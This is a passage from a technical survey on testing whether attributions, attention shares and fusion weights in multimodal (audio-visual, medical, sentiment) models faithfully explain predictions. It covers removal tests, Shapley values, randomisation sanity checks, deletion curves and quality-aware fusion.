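Removing a modality can change nothing even though the model uses it. Suppose a two-class model gets 90% of clips right with both picture and audio, 90% with either one alone, and 50% with neither. The removal effect of each modality is zero. With $V$ for accuracy, the audio's Shapley value and the interaction (which Hu and colleagues call cooperation) are

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\left[(0.9-0.9)+(0.9-0.5)\right]=0.2,\qquad V(a,p)-V(a)-V(p)+V(\varnothing)=-0.4$$

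The negative interaction shows that the modalities are redundant. If a model ignores the audio, removing the audio also leaves its score unchanged, but removing the picture lowers the score by 40 points and the interaction is zero. The test therefore has to include each modality alone, both together, and neither.

If a model can identify a dog from either the picture or the audio alone, that doesn't prove it uses both when both are present, because it might use the audio only when the picture is missing. Tests with conflicting inputs, such as a picture of a dog with the sound of a violin, can help show whether it uses both. It also helps to record the score as well as the label. If the picture and the audio each add 3 to the log-odds of "dog", removing one leaves the label unchanged but halves the score.

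When modalities are useful only in combination, shuffling them one at a time overstates their combined contribution. In one of Gat and colleagues' artificial datasets, the label depended on whether two inputs had the same sign. A neural network got every case right, and shuffling either input lowered its accuracy by 50 points. The two drops add up to 100 points, twice the network's lead over guessing, whereas in the redundant case they add up to zero.

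Removal effects are therefore a poor basis for calculating what percentage of a model's reliance falls on each input. *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) nevertheless does this. It sets one type of MRI scan at a time to zero, measures the drop in how accurately the network outlines the tumour, and divides each drop by the sum of all the drops. If two redundant scans caused drops of 0.002 and 0.001, and the others caused none, the formula would assign them 67% and 33% of the reliance, even though both drops are negligible.

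### When the replacement is unfamiliar

Removing an input can also have a large effect merely because the model is then given something unfamiliar. This was largely the case when Makino and colleagues tested a speech recogniser without audio. To avoid this problem, Madaan and colleagues shuffled inputs instead of using blank images and empty questions.

Shuffling still pairs inputs that don't belong together, as it does in InterSHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes two ways to draw the substitute, either without regard to the remaining inputs or from cases that fit them. The two methods give the same Shapley values only if the inputs are independent, and the picture and sound of the same event are not independent.

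For the dog clip, the first procedure could supply any soundtrack, while the second would nearly always supply a bark. The second avoids odd pairings of sound and picture, but it measures only whether this particular bark matters beyond what the picture already implies, so it could show no effect even for a classifier that relies heavily on barking. Using several kinds of replacement is safer, and any effect that appears with only one of them is suspect.

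### Comparing effects with attributions

The next step is to compare the ranking of removal effects with the ranking of attributions. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) does this for brain-tumour scans. It computes a Shapley value for each type of MRI scan from removal experiments and judges heatmaps against these values. Shapley values are a better standard than single removals because they give redundant modalities some credit.

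A ranking of two modalities matches by chance half the time, and even a ranking of four is weak evidence when the weights are nearly equal, as in BioSync. Comparing the change in output with the attribution for each clip is a better check. The set should include clips where the audio matters more and clips where the picture does, to catch a method that always favours one modality, as input times gradient did.

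Test scenes in which the relevant objects are known in advance can replace the removal experiment. *GridVQA-X* (2026) uses artificial scenes with distractor objects that are irrelevant to the correct answer, and it counts any explanation that credits them as "verifiably unfaithful". But if a distractor misled the model, an explanation that credits it would be faithful.

### Randomising the model

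In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by changing the model instead of the input. Saliency maps are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

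A second test compared the attribution maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps stayed nearly the same with random weights and resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

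When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, a bird's outline stayed visible in the input times gradient and integrated gradients maps, largely because both methods multiply by the input. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values. The same problem may affect modality shares, because methods such as MM-SHAP also discard signs before adding up the scores.

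Attention weights predictably fail part of the randomisation check because they don't include a token's effect on the label. Randomising the audio-visual classifier's final layer would ruin its predictions but leave every attention weight unchanged, because the model computes the weights before that layer. In a single fusion layer, randomising the value projection matrix would also leave the weights unchanged.

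An untrained network can also provide a baseline. If audio gets 63% of the attention in an untrained network because it has more tokens, a 65% share after training is little evidence that the model learned to prefer audio.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later found serious limits to these randomisation tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared them with a test that blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but clearly better in the blurring test.

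Binder and colleagues give two main reasons for the disagreement. The first is that noisy maps score well on the randomisation test. A map of random numbers would change completely after randomisation and get an excellent score, although it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

Second, randomising weights doesn't always change the model much. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, randomising one layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the originals, because skip connections carried information past that layer. A faithful explanation should then change little. Transformers have residual connections around every attention step, so the same problem probably affects fusion models. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to randomisation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

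The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, and its maps highlighted the correct object.

### An explanation audit from October 2026

A deletion curve shows how quickly the prediction changes as one removes inputs, starting with those with the highest attributions. An insertion curve shows how quickly it changes as one starts with an empty input and restores the removed inputs in the same order. Both check whether the ranking fits the model's behaviour, though unfamiliar inputs and redundancy can be problems for both.

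Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) used such curves in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* to audit a model that predicts sentiment from text, voice and face. They ran the complete model with all eight combinations of the three modalities to get exact Shapley values. They also hid one position in the sequence at a time and ranked the positions by how much the output changed.

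They then removed the top 10% of positions, the top 20%, and so on up to 80%. A separate test, much like an insertion curve, kept only the top positions. For comparison, they did the same with positions in random order. The table shows results for 728 video segments, and its first four rows are averages over each curve. Intensity is the predicted sentiment on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Ranked order | Random order |
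|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability of the predicted class, positions removed | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| Change in intensity, positions removed | 0.224 | 0.114 |
| Fall in probability of the predicted class, only these positions kept | −0.065 | 0.037 |
| Change in intensity, only these positions kept | 0.180 | 0.166 |
| Median number of removals before the class changed | 11 | 18 |

Removing highly ranked positions clearly had more effect than removing random ones. Keeping only the highly ranked positions made the predicted class more probable on average, but it moved the intensity slightly further from its original value than keeping random positions did. Kong and colleagues therefore don't claim that the highlighted positions are sufficient for the prediction.

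The ranking was likely to beat a random order in the removal test, because it came from hiding positions one at a time and the test hid the same positions cumulatively, so its success there is weak evidence for the method. Kong and colleagues didn't run attention or gradient rankings through the same test, so the results don't show how much better their method is than those alternatives.

For 37% of the segments, the model predicted the same class even after every position in the ranking was removed, so counting changed labels provides little information about these segments.

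Kong and colleagues also found that hiding a word has a different effect from deleting it. They hid words after the language encoder had processed the whole sentence, so the vectors of neighbouring words could still contain traces of the hidden one. They then deleted the most influential word from each segment's transcript and encoded the text again. The effects of hiding and deleting had a rank correlation of 0.67 for intensity but only 0.29 for the probability of the predicted class. Leftover traces may not explain the whole difference, because deletion also shifts the remaining words. Any test that masks tokens after an encoder has mixed them could leave similar traces.

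The audit didn't include weight randomisation or a comparison of the position rankings across training runs. Kong and colleagues leave both to future work.

### Repeating the explanation

Running the same explanation method several times on the same model and clip measures its sampling error. If the audio's share is 0.35 in one run and 0.60 in the next, neither figure is reliable. *LEMON* (2026), which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, proposes reporting the median share over repeated runs. But repetition can't reveal a consistent error. A deterministic model produces the same attention share on every run, whether or not that share is faithful.

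Retraining the model with another random seed or data split is a different test, because it produces a different model. Kibria and colleagues describe a stability measure, taken from a study of rumour detection, that compares the top features across data splits. It divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. Two top-ten lists with six features in common would score 6/14, or 0.43.

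A low score could mean that the explanation is unstable or that the models learned to use different features. Repeating the removal test on each model helps distinguish these cases. If the removal effects change along with the attributions, the explanations may be faithful to models that differ.

Stability is a problem for saliency maps in medicine too. Arun and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* and found that most were less repeatable and reproducible than networks trained to locate abnormalities directly. All eight failed at least one of the study's criteria.

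### Agarwal's three criteria

Agarwal turns several of these ideas into formal requirements. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, $x_{-m}$ the input with modality $m$ replaced by a neutral reference, and $E_m$ the explanation for that modality. The first criterion, modality influence, requires

$$\|E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\|\ \ge\ \alpha_m\,|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|-\beta_m$$

for some constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge 0$ that hold for all inputs. If removing the audio changes the output a lot, the audio's explanation must change too. With $\alpha_m=0.2$ and $\beta_m=0.05$, for example, a change of 2 in the output requires a change of at least 0.35 in the explanation.

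Agarwal writes that the explanation should stay the same when the model ignores a modality, but the inequality doesn't enforce this because it sets only a minimum for how much the explanation changes. If the output doesn't change, the right-hand side is zero or negative and every explanation passes, including an attention plot that gives 60% to an ignored soundtrack. Adding an upper limit on the change wouldn't fix this, because the soundtrack's share could be 60% both before and after. The constants also need to be set in advance, because if the output has a limited range, a large enough $\beta_m$ lets any explanation pass.

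The second criterion, synergistic faithfulness, tests the parts of a modality that the explanation highlights. Let $x_m^{\text{keep}}$ be the input with only those parts of modality $m$ kept, and $x_m^{\text{remove}}$ the input with only those parts removed. The other modalities stay intact. The explanation must satisfy

$$|f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{keep}})|\le\epsilon_m^{\text{keep}},\qquad |f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{remove}})|\ge\epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}$$

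so the highlighted parts must be sufficient for the output and also necessary. Agarwal wants both conditions to hold for every modality, but that is impossible when the model ignores one. In Agarwal's own example of a pneumonia model that ignores the X-ray, removing any region of the X-ray leaves the output unchanged, so even a perfect explanation fails the second condition. Redundant modalities cause the same failure.

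The third criterion, unified stability, limits how much explanations change when the input changes slightly:

$$\|E_m(x)-E_m(x')\|\le L'_m\,\|x_m-x'_m\|,\qquad \|E_n(x_m+\eta_m)-E_n(x)\|\le L_{n,m}\,\|\eta_m\|$$

In the first inequality, $x'$ has the same meaning as $x$ and differs from it only in modality $m$. In the second, a tiny change $\eta_m$ to modality $m$ must have little effect on the explanation for another modality $n$. The constants $L$ set how much change is acceptable.

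An explanation that never changes would satisfy both inequalities. The inequalities also don't require the output to stay the same, although Kibria and colleagues include that condition in their definition of robustness. Without that condition, the criterion could penalise an explanation for changing when a tiny edit to the input also changed the prediction.

Agarwal illustrates the criteria with examples but doesn't score any explanation method against them, and no later study seems to test all three. Kong and colleagues' curves come close to the second criterion, but they rank positions across the whole sequence instead of testing each modality separately. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) is related to the first. It asks a vision-language model what it would answer with a modality removed or added, then supplies the changed input and compares the answers. This tests the model's description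 of itself, whereas Agarwal's criterion concerns how an explanation changes.

### A protocol for the audio-visual classifier

The checks work best in combination. For the classifier that labels two-second clips, a reasonable procedure for testing the audio's attention share would be:

1. Record the audio share, the label and the log-odds of the predicted class for each clip. Make a harmless change, such as saving the soundtrack in another format, to see how much these numbers vary anyway.
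2. Replace the audio, the picture, and then both. Use soundtracks and pictures from other clips, keeping substitutes from the same class separate from the rest, and repeat with a second kind of replacement.
3. For noisy clips, also swap the noise for other samples of noise.
4. Compare the changes in log-odds with the audio shares clip by clip, and use the runs with both inputs replaced to look for redundancy.
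5. Measure the audio share in an untrained network, then repeat the whole procedure on several retrained classifiers.

In the earlier example, a clip of a dog has static on its soundtrack and an audio share of 0.6. Suppose the classifier's log-odds for "dog" stay at 3 whatever replaces the static, but fall to −1 when the picture is replaced, again whatever the audio is. Because changing the audio makes no difference even when the picture is replaced, redundancy can't explain the first result. The audio had no effect in any combination, so its large share is misleading.

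The table shows what one can conclude from replacing the audio. A shift counts only if it is larger than the variation caused by the harmless change in step 1. Ni and colleagues' noise test belongs in the lower left cell, because attention stayed mostly on the audio while noise in the soundtrack lowered accuracy.

| | The output moves | The output doesn't move |
|---|---|---|
| **The attribution moves** | The audio affects the prediction and the attribution responds. If larger changes in one go with larger changes in the other across clips, the attribution is probably faithful. | The attribution responds to a change that made no difference to the prediction. It is misleading unless the picture made up for the lost audio, which replacing both can reveal. |
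| **The attribution doesn't move** | The audio affects the prediction. A small audio share misses this. A large share may be correct, because the model may rely on the replacement as much as on the original. | There is no sign that the model used the audio. A small share fits this result. A large share is misleading unless the picture made up for the lost audio. |

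## Can fusion weights be trained to follow input quality, and do they then explain the prediction?

Researchers can train fusion weights to fall as an input gets noisier, and models with such weights usually lose less accuracy on noisy data. But researchers rarely test whether these weights explain the predictions. Most report that accuracy rose and that the weights moved in a sensible direction, but don't compare the weights with how much the prediction changes when each input is removed.

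Training fusion weights to follow input quality is useful in practice because the best source can change. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary camera, which usually provides richer information by day, and an infrared camera, which often does better at night. No fixed pair of weights suits both day and night. Ni and colleagues' query rotation makes attention respond more to noise, but only indirectly, by interrupting one modality's dominance during training. A more direct approach is to corrupt some inputs during training and train the weights to respond to the corruption.

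### A small selector on a frozen model

When a whole network trains on noisy data, its encoders may learn to cope with the noise, so better accuracy doesn't show that the fusion weights improved. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing everything except the part that sets the weights. The name comes from a theory that specialised brain systems exchange information through a shared space of limited capacity. In the model, an encoder turns each modality into a vector $g_i$ in a shared space, and fusion is

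$$z=\tanh\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. The researchers first trained the shared space on clean data with random weights, then trained classifiers on top of it, also on clean data. They froze both and trained a small selector on corrupted inputs, using only the classification error. The selector fuses the modalities with equal weights to form a query, compares this query with one key per modality, and applies a softmax.

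One dataset, Simple Shapes, describes geometric shapes with an image, a text and a list of attributes, and the researchers added noise to two of these three inputs. The other, MM-IMDb, pairs film posters with plot summaries, and the task is to predict the genres. The researchers applied up to four corruptions to either the poster or the summary. On Simple Shapes, the selector has only 4,544 trainable parameters, while two rivals trained end to end have 92,578 and 113,340. The selector still outperformed both at most noise levels that differed from the training level.

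The weight on a corrupted modality fell as corruption rose, with a correlation of −0.64 on Simple Shapes and −0.29 on MM-IMDb. A linear relationship with corruption therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation in the weights on Simple Shapes and 8% on MM-IMDb (the squared correlations). With thousands of films, the tiny p-values show only that the relationship isn't zero.

The unexplained variation may have causes other than error. Each weight also depends on the state of the other modalities, and a selector that switched an input off whenever it detected any noise would also show a weak linear correlation. On MM-IMDb, even four corruptions lowered performance by only 7%, so avoiding them could improve performance only slightly. Some posters may also be better indicators of a film's genre than others.

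This design removes some of the usual reasons why a modality's weight differs from its effect on the output. Each modality has one vector, and none can bypass the weighted sum, so a modality with a weight near zero can affect the output only by changing the query. A large weight is harder to interpret because training pulls the vectors for the image, text and attributes of the same shape together, and weights have little effect when the vectors are nearly alike. Removing a clean modality with a weight of 0.6 might therefore change nothing. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues don't report the effect of removing each modality, so their results support using the weights as a partial signal of corruption, but not as a measure of contribution.

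Some models use gates, which are learned numbers that scale the information passing through a layer. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) describes a sentiment model whose visual gates closed and audio gates opened, without being trained to, when the researchers removed the picture at test time. The paper calls this "genuine modality-specific flow control". The test shows that the gates respond to a missing input, but the researchers measured only the gates, and an audio gate can open without changing the predicted sentiment.

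Gates can also mislead when the modalities mix before they reach the gate. In *PQFA*, which combines text and images, cross-attention adds image information to the text representation before the gate. Wang and Shang (2026) write that a gate value near 1 means the fused feature "relies more on the text representation", but this can include relying on image information.

### Estimating noise and correcting for dependence

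Wei and colleagues train a network to estimate how noisy each input is. They add Gaussian noise of known strength to a modality, encode the result as a probability distribution instead of a single vector, and have the network predict the noise strength from the distribution's variance. They trained only on Gaussian noise, but the method also worked well with salt noise.

On CREMA-D, the emotion dataset that Ni and colleagues also used, the weight from this estimator fell smoothly to almost zero as visual noise increased. Probabilistic embedding, a common alternative, did not respond to weak noise and still gave considerable weight to a badly corrupted picture. But like any signal-quality check, a noise estimator would probably miss irrelevant inputs such as the clear piano music, so these would keep their weight.

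The method's other component measures dependence, which is the size of a modality's removal effect on the class scores. Wei and colleagues scale the two values to add up to 2. On CREMA-D, dependence was about 1.6 for audio and 0.4 for vision at every level of visual noise. They then set the weights by

$$\frac{w_a}{w_v}=\frac{\rho_v\,D_v}{\rho_a\,D_a}$$

where $\rho$ is the squared noise estimate and $D$ the dependence of audio ($a$) or vision ($v$). If both inputs are equally clean, the ratio is 0.4 to 1.6, which gives audio a weight of 0.2 and vision a weight of 0.8.

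The method therefore deliberately gives more weight to the modality the model depends on less. Wei and colleagues want to stop the model from neglecting vision, which is harder to learn from and would otherwise be further disadvantaged whenever it was noisy. Multiplying each modality's weight by the model's dependence on it gives 0.32 for both, so the intended result is equal influence. Under this method, a vision weight of 0.8 does not mean that the model "relied 80% on vision."

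The paper doesn't report how much removing each modality changes the reweighted model's output, so it is unknown whether the influence is equal. The constant dependence of 0.4 probably doesn't account for the weights, since an image with almost no weight should have almost no effect.

On clean CREMA-D data, the method scored 70.0%, against 68.6% for the next best system. With Gaussian noise in half the data, the scores were 67.5% and 60.3%. Accuracy on the noisy data fell to 64.6% without the noise estimator and to 64.1% without the dependence correction. On the other two datasets in this test, removing the noise estimator hurt more, although Wei and colleagues write that removing the dependence correction hurts most. These experiments show that both components help accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the weights explain a prediction.

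### Supervising attention directly

Mai, Han and Hu (2025), in *Supervised Attention Mechanism for Low-quality Multimodal Data*, add training losses for the attention scores themselves. The method, SAM-LML, needs no human labels for which inputs matter. Instead, it creates comparisons automatically. A query's score with an original key, $A$, must exceed its score with a key made from Gaussian noise, $A^{\text{noise}}$, by a margin $\gamma$:

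$$L=\max(A^{\text{noise}}-A+\gamma,\;0)$$

With a margin of 1, the value used on two sentiment datasets, scores of 1.2 for the original and 0.9 for the noise give a loss of 0.7. The loss reaches zero when the original leads by at least 1, but the noise key could still get up to 37% of the original's weight in the same softmax, because $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37. The loss therefore trains the model to score the original above the noise but doesn't require it to ignore the noise.

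A similar comparison is used for irrelevant information. A network splits each representation into a part that helps predict the label and a part that doesn't, and the original representation must score higher than the unhelpful part. Other losses require the weights within a row to differ from each other and increase attention between neighbouring moments.

Removing the supervision lowered accuracy on CMU-MOSI, a set of video clips with sentiment labels, from 49.4% to 45.8% over seven sentiment classes and from 89.2% to 85.6% over two.

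Mai and colleagues compared heatmaps of the attention weights after replacing the language features at five positions in one clip with noise. Supervised attention gave these positions low weights, while ordinary attention gave two of them higher weights than intact positions. When they put noise in the voice or face features, ordinary attention tended to highlight all of it. The heatmaps are good examples of ordinary attention failing to respond to noise. The supervised model's low weights for noise are less informative, because the researchers had trained it to give Gaussian noise low scores. They didn't test whether removing highly weighted positions changed the prediction more than removing others.

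They tested robustness by mixing noise into every modality at the same rate, in both training and testing. As the rate rose from 10% to 70%, two-class accuracy on CMU-MOSI fell only from 88.4% to 87.3%. But the model had no cleaner modality to favour, so these results provide little evidence about whether weights shift between modalities when one fails.

### Reliability is not contribution

Even a weight that followed input quality perfectly could be a poor measure of contribution, because contribution also depends on the other inputs and on how the model uses them. For this reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues measured input reliability and contribution separately from attention in BioSync.

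In the constructed cases below, a positive score means "dog". Each modality adds its weight times the effect of its value. Removing the audio gives the picture a weight of 1.

| | Picture | Audio | Score with both | Score without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a dog, clear bark | 0.5 × 3 | 0.5 × 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Clear picture of a dog that looks like a wolf, faint bark under static | 0.9 × (−0.2) | 0.1 × 3 | 0.12 | −0.20 |

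Removing the clear bark doesn't change the prediction, even though it has half the weight, because it repeats what the picture shows. The faint bark has only a tenth of the weight but determines the label, because the picture, though sharp, isn't enough to determine it. All four weights are reasonable measures of reliability. Making them track noise more closely wouldn't make them better measures of contribution, and in the noisy case it might lower the audio's weight further.

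### Building contribution into the model

An earlier line of work tried to build relevance scores into the fusion step. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, proposed InTense, which calculates a modality's relevance from the size of the final layer's weights on its features. In the simplest version of the formula, the score is

$$\beta_m=\frac{\|w_m\|}{\sum_k\|w_k\|}$$

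This works only if the features have similar sizes, because a modality with features ten times as large needs weights only a tenth as large for the same effect. InTense therefore scales every modality's features to the same average length.

InTense also multiplies features from different modalities and scores each product as an extra input. Without a correction, these interactions score too high. For example, if one feature is always 1, multiplying it by an audio feature reproduces the audio feature, so the model appears to use an interaction when it is using only the audio. InTense prevents this by centring the features so that none can act as a constant.

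In *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, Varshneya and colleagues tested the relevance scores on data where the informative inputs were known. According to the appendix, each example had ten sequences of random letters, and only three could contain a planted pattern that revealed the class, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The relevance scores rose with the probability and were very low for the seven irrelevant sequences. When the label depended on the exclusive-or of two modalities, InTense correctly gave a high score only to their interaction.

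This is better evidence about irrelevant inputs than a rise in accuracy. But Varshneya and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of models trained on one modality each, not with the effect of removing each modality. These two measures should roughly agree when the modalities are independent, as they were in the ten-sequence test, but not when they are redundant. If two modalities had identical features, the penalty on the final layer in the simplest version would be the same however the model divided the weight between them, so relevance scores of 50–50 and 100–0 would fit equally well. InTense also gives one set of scores for the whole model, so the audio score can't fall for a single clip with a bad soundtrack.

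Setting the weights from measured contribution doesn't guarantee that the two match either. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) multiplies each modality's Shapley value by a measure of how much its performance is improving during training. A modality that contributes a lot but has stopped improving therefore gets less weight. The paper compares this formula with alternatives by accuracy.

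In *MERIT*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) measure each input's contribution directly instead of using fusion weights as explanations. Their model identifies which of four people a listener is paying attention to, which could help a hearing aid amplify the right voice. It uses brain activity (EEG), eye tracking, head motion, movement in the scene and video of the spot where the listener is looking. They shuffle these five streams across test examples in all 32 combinations and calculate each stream's Shapley value from the resulting accuracies.

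With the EEG alone, the model was right 69.2% of the time, and the EEG contributed 39.7 percentage points. With all five streams, accuracy rose to 81.7%, but the EEG's contribution fell to 22.2 points, below the 28.7 points for the video of where the listener was looking. Alavi and Williamson conclude that the extra streams let the model rely less on the EEG. They consider this a serious problem because people sometimes listen to one person while looking at another, which is when a hearing aid most needs the EEG.

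Their conclusion may be right, but overlap between streams could produce the same drop. Suppose accuracy is 27% with everything shuffled, 69% with only the EEG intact, 70% with only the video intact and 82% with both. The EEG adds 42 points on its own and 12 when the video is also intact, so its Shapley value is the average, 27 points, even though the model can still reach 69% from the EEG alone. Alavi and Williamson acknowledge that Shapley values split shared credit. The accuracy with only the EEG intact, one of their 32 combinations, would help show whether the fused model had become worse at using the EEG.

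They also tried to reward contribution with an extra loss, which penalised the model if replacing a stream with zeros or with another example's recording didn't lower the right answer's score enough. They tested this loss with and without modality dropout, which hides streams at random during training. The last three columns show contributions in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | EEG | Eye tracking | Scene movement |
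|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, no dropout | 81.7 | 22.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Reward, no dropout | 82.4 | 21.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| No reward, dropout | 80.9 | 22.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Reward, dropout | 78.8 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The reward didn't raise the EEG's contribution, so they left it out of the final model. They argue that a measurement that training can't raise is "worth trusting". But the contributions of eye tracking and scene movement did rise, with and without dropout. The reward acted most strongly on streams that worked well alone but had little effect in the fused model, and the EEG was rarely one of them.

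The final model uses contribution only to choose which saved version to keep. Alavi and Williamson add the total contribution to that of the weakest stream and pick the version with the highest sum, rather than the most accurate one. In an earlier experiment, this raised the EEG's contribution from 10.4 to 11.8 points, a small gain that could be chance. MERIT also learns a weight for each stream when it combines their predictions of which loudspeaker the listener is facing. Alavi and Williamson don't compare these weights with the measured contributions, although they have both.
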